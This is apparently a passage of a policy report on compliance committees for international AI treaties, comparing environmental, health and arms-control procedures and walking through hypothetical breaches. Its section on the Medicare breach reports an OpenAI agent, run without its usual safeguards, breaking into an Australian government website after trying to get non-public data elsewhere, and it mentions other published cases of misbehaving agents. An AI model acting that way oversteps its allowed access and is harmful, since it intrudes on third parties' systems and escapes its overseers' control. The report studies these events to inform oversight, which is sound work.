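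Parts of the draft resemble the advisory work of environmental committees. Researchers, organisations and governments can ask the technical body whether a project counts as restricted research. Each Party must also set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries of restricted methods. But the compliance procedure is designed for cases with an accuser and an accused. If Sandria cannot find all its chips because it never kept a register, Article XI provides no money, training or extra time to help it.

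### Who questions the state when its company is in breach?

An AI treaty would have to regulate companies as well as governments. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, focus mainly on the companies. They propose a treaty requiring developers who train models above a computing threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. It would ideally cover military models too. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and judge the risks. If they found a risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure development paused.

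The proposal clearly states what should happen when a model is dangerous, but not what should happen when a state ignores that verdict. Suppose Sandria's institute tells its leading AI company to stop training, and the government lets the company continue for fear of falling behind. The proposal makes Sandria responsible for enforcing the pause, but doesn't specify who would question Sandria or what could follow. Negotiators could still add a procedure, since the proposal is a list of recommended provisions rather than a finished treaty.

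They would also have to decide whose tests to trust. The most thorough tests require access to a model's internal workings, which an institute may get only for models developed in its own country. The other Parties would then depend on Sandria's institute to report honestly on a company that Sandria may regard as a national asset. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results, which would spread the work but not remove the conflict of interest.

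Their review of other proposals suggests that this gap is common. It discusses five processes that would support an agreement: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verifying compliance and offering incentives. The list does not include a process for dealing with a state after verification has found a problem. Villalobos and Maas had already complained in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024) that many proposals for AI institutions neglect treaty design and rely on loose analogies with existing organisations.

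One proposal in the review, by Robert Trager and others, does attach a consequence to a state's conduct. A new international organisation would certify states that both meet its standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The trade restriction resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rules for countries outside the treaty and would give the certifying body something to offer that governments want. The idea draws on a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties had been more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. That finding counts against relying on advice alone, although trade treaties may also work better because their members profit from keeping them.

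### Reputation and the right to leave

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a limit on AI training should end. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO in which no government can switch off another's chips, so governments would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation.

Finke's proposed agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement's limit, such as progress in AI safety research. If the Parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A Party could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

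The four-month notice period comes from an estimate of how quickly a rival outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and Finke wants members to have time to respond. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent of the notice periods were of similar length or shorter.

Finke doesn't design a compliance procedure, but this notice period would limit how long one could take. Under the Montreal rules, Sandria's missed report reached the committee about eight months after the first letter. With a four-month exit clause, Sandria could have given notice when the letter arrived and left before the committee met. Kyoto's fast track, which takes about 14 weeks, would just have fitted within the four months. The other Parties could object that a letter from a committee is not an extraordinary circumstance,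 but the paper leaves open what would happen if they rejected a Party's reasons for leaving.

Reputation also works only if other governments learn about the breach from a source they believe. A Party that secretly exceeded the training limit would keep its good reputation until someone exposed the breach.

### Public reviews and help for poorer countries

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also relies on reputation, but it proposes that an international body publicly assess each country's record. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the expert group, whose contributors included people from Alibaba and Tencent.

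The group proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Regular reviews would examine whether countries follow the rules, carry out their policies and deliver the aid they promised. The results would affect each country's international standing, partly to discourage governments from withdrawing. The group also proposes emergency procedures for suspending dangerous research, and binding ways to settle disputes between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

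The report cites two very different models for the reviews. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material. The other is the World Trade Organization's trade policy review, in which governments discuss one another's policies. The WTO keeps this review separate from enforcement, so a similar review could be an uncontroversial way to examine published AI laws, but it would not find a hidden data centre. The World Internet Conference does not choose between the two models or specify who could start a case, who would decide it or how long each step could take.

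It goes much further than the American draft on assistance. It notes that 118 of the UN's 193 members had not taken part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. It would adjust each country's duties to its level of development, fund AI infrastructure and provide long-term training. Countries that met agreed targets could have some of their debt forgiven.

A facilitative committee's two main functions are review and assistance, but the proposal separates them. If Sandria failed to send a safety report, one body would presumably record the failure while another ran the training programmes, without the link to funding that made the Montreal Protocol's committee useful. The proposal's list of precedents includes several ideas from environmental treaties, such as scientific assessments, different duties for richer and poorer countries, and the Global Environment Facility, but not the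 treaties' compliance committees.

### Could a framework convention include a committee?

A framework convention sets general duties, creates institutions, and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The ozone treaties developed this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed no binding cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later.

Villalobos and Maas thought in 2024 that a framework convention might be the most workable approach for AI, but warned that many such conventions had been ineffective. They therefore recommended a hybrid treaty with a wide scope and, on subjects where governments already agree, specific obligations and mechanisms for carrying them out. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas would also list the planned protocols in advance with a timetable, and offer members market access and a share of AI's benefits.

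The Stockholm Convention's long delay suggests that the advice to settle the mechanisms early is sound. A mechanism for carrying out obligations could well include a compliance committee. The committee could start with reports and other duties that governments accept, and negotiators could give it further tasks in each protocol, though they might never agree on the most important protocols.

### The case for committees in other fields

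The argument for facilitative committees also holds outside environmental treaties. Foster and Voigt's point about early action applies to any treaty whose breaches endanger many countries at once, and governments can lack staff, data or equipment in any field.

Public health provides the closest test of whether facilitative committees would suit AI agreements. The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization. Amendments adopted in 2024 created a committee to help countries carry out the regulations. Like the Paris Agreement's committee, it must be non-adversarial and non-punitive.

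One reason to use a facilitative committee is that honest reporting can hurt the country that does it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region within days. A committee that could punish countries would give them another reason not to report. The same could be true of AI incidents. A government that admits one of its companies lost control of a model may expect rivals to demand sanctions and customers to go elsewhere. A facilitative committee would not prevent either reaction.

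The health committee also differs from most environmental ones in that all the Parties belong to it and it need meet only once every two years. It may therefore become more of a forum than a place to examine individual cases. The amendments took effect in September 2025, too recently to show whether the committee makes governments report outbreaks sooner. But its creation shows that governments will accept a facilitative body in a field where information affects national security, at least when the body has no power to inspect them.

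## Would a facilitative committee suit security-sensitive AI obligations?

A facilitative committee would probably suit a duty to build a national institute that can test AI models, and could help with late paperwork from governments that lack staff. It would be nearly useless against a leading AI power that trained a forbidden model in secret. These are inferences from other treaties and from research on verifying AI activities, because no AI agreement has produced a compliance case.

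An obligation is *security-sensitive* if checking compliance requires information that a state guards for military, intelligence or commercial reasons. Some AI obligations are much more sensitive than others. A government can let visitors tour its testing institute, but it will not readily show them the code of a military model.

### Five tests

The record of the environmental and arms control procedures suggests five questions to ask about an obligation before giving it to a facilitative committee.

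1. Is a breach likelier to come from incapacity or from choice? Help does little about a government that has decided not to comply.
2. Can other countries detect a breach without the state's help? The Montreal Protocol's committee missed the CFC-11 emissions because it worked from national reports.
3. How soon does the harm become irreversible? A procedure that takes a year is adequate only if the problem can wait that long.
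4. Can rivals see the evidence? If it is also a military secret, the accused state has a respectable reason to withhold it, and other governments cannot tell that reason from an excuse.
5. Is there a benefit worth withholding? Otherwise the committee has no leverage over a government that ignores its advice.

A facilitative committee can do nothing about a breach that is both deliberate and hidden from other countries. If a deliberate breach is visible, other countries can at least argue with the government responsible. A government that tried to comply and failed may come forward to get help, even if nobody else can see the failure.

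The entries below are inferences about four possible obligations.

| Obligation | Likelier cause of a breach | Detectable from outside? | Time until irreversible harm | Can rivals see the evidence? | Benefit to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to evaluate models | Incapacity | Mostly | Years | Mostly | Money, training, early access to models |
| Declaring large computing sites | Either | Partly, from chip sales | Months, if the site hides something | Partly | Supply of chips |
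| Reporting incidents | Either | Rarely | Days or weeks | After removing sensitive details | Little that other countries could safely withhold |
| Limits on training | Choice | Poorly | Days or weeks | Hardly | Supply of chips, unless the state makes its own |

### Testing institutes and computing sites

A facilitative committee would best suit a duty to maintain a testing institute. A government that fell short would most likely do so because it lacked specialists, whom AI companies can pay far more. Other countries could see whether the institute existed, whom it employed and what it published.

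The committee should be wary of an institute's own account of its abilities. Under the International Health Regulations, governments have scored their own preparedness an estimated 20 per cent higher than joint reviews with outside experts did. A better check would be to give every institute the same model with planted faults and count how many each one found, much as health agencies rehearse an outbreak. The committee would have to revise the exercise often. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought the science of evaluation was still too young to verify many important properties of AI systems, so even a well-funded institute might miss something serious.

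Computing sites are harder to judge, because a missing declaration can result from a disorganised ministry or a secret programme. Outsiders can gather their own evidence by tracking AI chips from the factories onwards. Scher and Thiergart recommend this instead of searching for hidden data centres, since the supply chain is narrow.

Suppose chipmakers' records show 40,000 chips going to Sandria, and Sandria declares sites that hold 31,000. The other 9,000 may be in storage, broken, resold or hidden. A committee can ask about them without accusing anyone, and inspectors could count the chips and install cameras with existing technology.

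This check fails if smugglers have brought in unrecorded chips. Sandria might also refuse to let inspectors into a military site, where a rival could learn something even from the number of chips. One proposed remedy is to verify each chip's rough location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the response, so this method needs much better protection against tampering.

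### The Medicare breach and late reports of incidents

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor.

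The government heard about it almost twelve weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents that a minister tabled in parliament:

- 54 days from the breach on 19 June, Australian time, to 12 August, by which date OpenAI's security team had recorded it.
- 29 days until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.
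- Nine days until the news had reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

These delays had different causes. For most of the summer, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That delay seems to have come from weak monitoring, which a better system could fix.

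OpenAI chose to delay for the next month. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

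The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also observed that developers see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else. Services Australia evidently learned of the break-in from the company that had caused it, so a treaty could not rely on the injured country to notice an incident.

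Suppose an AI agreement had required governments to report incidents within three days of learning about them. Australia could have met that deadline in September, and other countries would still have heard about a June incident three months late. If OpenAI had not told the United States, where it is based, either, the US government could truthfully have said it had nothing to report. A useful agreement would therefore require each government to pass a law making its companies report incidents quickly, and then to forward those reports.

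This also complicates the question of whether a failure to comply reflects incapacity or choice. A company may choose to wait while its government has no legal power to hurry it. A committee could help that government write a law and could check from public documents whether the law existed. Checking whether companies were obeying the law would be much harder and would require audits or employees willing to talk.

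### Limits on training

A limit on training is the obligation least suited to a facilitative committee. Only a few countries can build the largest models, and they have the staff to count the calculations they use in training, so a breach would almost certainly be deliberate.

Researchers have proposed several ways to detect a forbidden training run. A data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, and a verifier could check the register by repeating a sample of the work elsewhere. The data centre would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Repeating the work requires a facility that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another idea is to restrict the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups can be used to answer users' questions but not to train a large model together.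 In 2024 most of these methods still needed years of development.

A government that wanted to cheat could also split a training run between many small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that 5,000 chips might escape attention and still contribute to a large run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that, which is a reasonable assumption, 5,000 chips alone would perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second.

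- 5,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second
- 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁸) = 500,000 seconds, or just under six days

The 2025 draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ calculations. A secret cluster of this size could reach that limit in about five days, which is how long a suspected government has to explain itself. It would take longer if the sites were far apart and less time with newer chips.

The harm from a violation is also hard to undo, because a trained model is a file and its owner can store copies in many places. A whistleblower may be the best hope of discovering a violation before the harm is done.

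### Two cases under one procedure

A hypothetical AI agreement copies the Montreal Protocol's procedure unchanged. It requires each Party to declare its large computing sites by 31 January and bans anyone from training a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations.

Sandria has one large site and declares nothing. The secretariat writes to the government in February. In April Sandria replies that two officials handle all its AI policy, and that the site's foreign owner refuses to say how many chips the site has because no Sandrian law requires it to. The committee meets in July, recommends a short model law and finds a lawyer to help adapt it. Sandria issues a decree in September and sends the declaration in October, nearly nine months late. The delay does little damage, because the chipmaker's records had already shown roughly how large the site was. The decree will also make next year's declaration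 easier.

Corland, a fictional leading AI power, declares its known sites on time. On 1 February it starts a secret run on 5,000 undeclared chips, aiming for ten times the limit. At the speed calculated above, the run takes 58 days and ends on 31 March.

The declaration looks complete, so the secretariat has no reason to write to anyone. A rival government hears of the run from an agent inside Corland in early March, but a complaint must include supporting information, which could expose the agent. The rival hesitates and complains on 1 April, a day too late. Corland receives a copy within two weeks and has three months to reply. In mid-July it answers that the buildings belong to its armed forces and that the accusation is false. The committee asks to visit, but Corland does not invite it. When the governing body meets in November, Corland has had the model for more than seven months and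 can block any decision that requires consensus.

The committee's patience helped Corland as much as it helped Sandria. The procedure would also have failed Corland if Corland had been innocent, because a government that really was using those chips for military logistics could not have proved it without revealing military information. A rival could have kept repeating the accusation for years.

### How much can change during a case?

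Twelve Parties to the Paris Agreement with overdue documents had still not answered the committee 17 months after the deadline for climate plans. Such a delay is frustrating but tolerable in a climate treaty. AI changes faster, and METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides one illustration of how much faster.

METR measures a model's *time horizon* by giving it tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take such a person ten hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow about 26-fold in 17 months (17 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.7 doublings, and 2^4.7 ≈ 26).

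| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon at this pace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | 1.07 times |
| Reply to the secretariat under the Montreal Protocol | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Kyoto's fast track | About 14 weeks | 1.9 times |
| Sandria's missed ozone report, from deadline to decision | Almost 14 months | 15 times |
| Silent Parties under the Paris Agreement | 17 months | 26 times |

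The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which would make the growth over 17 months about 19-fold. The calculation also becomes implausible over long periods. An average Aarhus finding took 6.9 years, and the calculated growth over that time is more than eight million-fold, a figure treaty planners should not rely on.

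A 26-fold longer time horizon does not mean that a model is 26 times as intelligent or dangerous, or that it can work unsupervised for the length of its horizon, since it fails at half of the tasks of that length. The difficulty of a tenfold increase also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

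The measure also favours work that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff, according to Newsroom America, found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on work inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

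The facts of a case can go out of date before a compliance committee decides it. A government might promise in January to add safeguards suited to current models, and by the next winter its companies could be running systems that those safeguards were not designed for.

Delay also affects governments that comply. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If either country secretly broke a training limit that the other obeyed, a case that took fourteen months would last twice as long as that gap. This is an inference, but a government deciding whether to join would probably make the same calculation.

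### The case for facilitation

Most of the useful information about AI is held by companies and governments that can keep it private, so an agreement depends on them volunteering some of it. They are more likely to do so if admitting a problem gets them help. If a treaty imposed a sanction for each of the 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI published, other companies would look less carefully for such cases in their own systems.

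Security rivals have sometimes used a private forum successfully. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up under START I, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Its diplomats, officers and technical experts met in confidence several times a year and decided by consensus. The two governments resolved their disputes through it and through ordinary diplomacy. However, each could also inspect the other's bases and watch them by satellite, so neither had to rely on candour alone.

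A gentle procedure could also bring in more countries. If an agreement covered only countries that already had strong AI laws, a company could put its chips somewhere else. The threat of penalties is most likely to keep out governments like Sandria's, and nobody has a right to question a government that never joined. Helping such countries also improves safety directly. Under Sandria's new decree, for example, its government would learn for the first time how many chips the country had.

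This argument is persuasive for weaker states and honest mistakes. It has little relevance to Corland, which has plenty of officials and would lose something important by being candid.

### The case against it

Concealment is the most serious objection, because a committee's goodwill cannot overcome it. The Biological Weapons Convention relied on governments' own reports, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency had inspectors, yet an opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Friendly dialogue could make matters worse if other governments took a suspected violator's polite replies as evidence that it was complying.

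A facilitative committee also can't impose penalties to deter cheating. A country caught cheating faces only embarrassment and a request for a compliance plan. Suppose Corland values a secret AI model at 100 and would keep it even if other countries found out. If they have a one-in-five chance of finding out, Corland expects to lose by cheating only if the penalty exceeds 500 (100 ÷ 0.2). If that chance rises to four in five, a penalty above 125 is enough. Few governments would agree to a penalty of 500, so better detection would probably deter cheating more than harsher threats would.

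Even sanctions work slowly on a determined government. After inspectors found Iran in violation of its nuclear safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported it to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in 2015, thirteen years after its secret nuclear sites were revealed. The United States left that deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance. A similar process would be far too slow to stop an AI training run that takes two months.

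Private forums also stop working when one side no longer wants them. When the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance with New START, a later nuclear treaty, in January 2023, the treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### Could better rules answer the objections?

Negotiators could change the procedure in several ways. None of the combinations below has been tried in an AI treaty, and the numbers are only suggestions.

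Drafters could start by dividing the work as Kyoto did. A facilitative track would handle obligations on testing institutes and routine declarations, and a track with inspectors would handle training limits. Since a late declaration might hide a forbidden training run, published rules should determine when a case moves from the facilitative track to the inspectors. The trigger could be a second missed deadline or a gap of more than 5,000 between chips sold and chips declared. Technical staff should apply these rules, because committee members may deadlock, as Kyoto's facilitative branch did over South Africa's complaint.

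Deadlines need to be realistic as well as short. Services Australia, a large agency in a rich country, took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email and five days to confirm the fault. A five-day limit for a full explanation would have expired that day. A fairer rule would require an acknowledgement within a day, a provisional account within a week and a complete one within a month. The International Health Regulations already require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a possible emergency. Every Party would also need a contact point monitored day and night. These measures would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to discover its own incident.

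Self-referral would be more attractive with some legal protection. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Australian government has accepted a recommendation to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The model is Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information a company volunteers about a cyber incident. The government also plans penalties for companies that fail to report rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The combination makes sense because both measures give companies a reason to report early.

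A treaty should protect a government from penalties only if it reports a breach before anyone else raises it and then stops the breach. Without the second condition, Corland could finish a forbidden training run, confess the next day and keep the model without penalty. But stopping the breach would mean locking the model away under outside supervision, so many governments might prefer to say nothing.

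Cleared experts, whom both sides allow to see secret material, could reduce the problem of evidence. A small-scale precedent is METR's work at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, where METR studied as an outside evaluator how far AI was speeding up the company's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made deletions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

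A committee could use the same arrangement to tell other governments whether a suspicion was justified without telling them how a model worked. This would also protect the accuser's evidence, since Corland's rival could show its agent's report to the experts alone. Managed access offers a similar compromise for inspections inside a building. But the arrangement depends on trust. Anthropic let METR in, whereas Corland would be facing a serious accusation. The experts might also disagree, since METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The United States and China might not accept any third party as neutral and might prefer to send their own people, as the nuclear powers did. START I let each country permanently station inspectors outside some of the other's facilities to check vehicles and containers.

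Finally, a case could move to a political body automatically when the time for technical work ran out. The nuclear agency's board can refer a state to the Security Council, but it has to decide to do so. The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so referring a case about either of them would achieve little. It would be better to send cases to the agreement's own governing body, provided that the accused Party could not vote on its own case. A missed deadline or a refusal to admit the experts should trigger the transfer, so that no government has to take responsibility for starting it.

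Under rules like these, Corland's rival might be willing to complain on 1 March, because only cleared experts would see its evidence. Corland would have to give a provisional account by 8 March. If it admitted the experts, they might find the run before it finished at the end of the month. If it refused, the case would go to the governing body within days, and other Parties could stop selling Corland chips while the run was under way. A country that made its own chips could continue the run anyway, but the other governments would at least know in March that it had turned the experts away, instead of arguing in November about whether there was anything to find.
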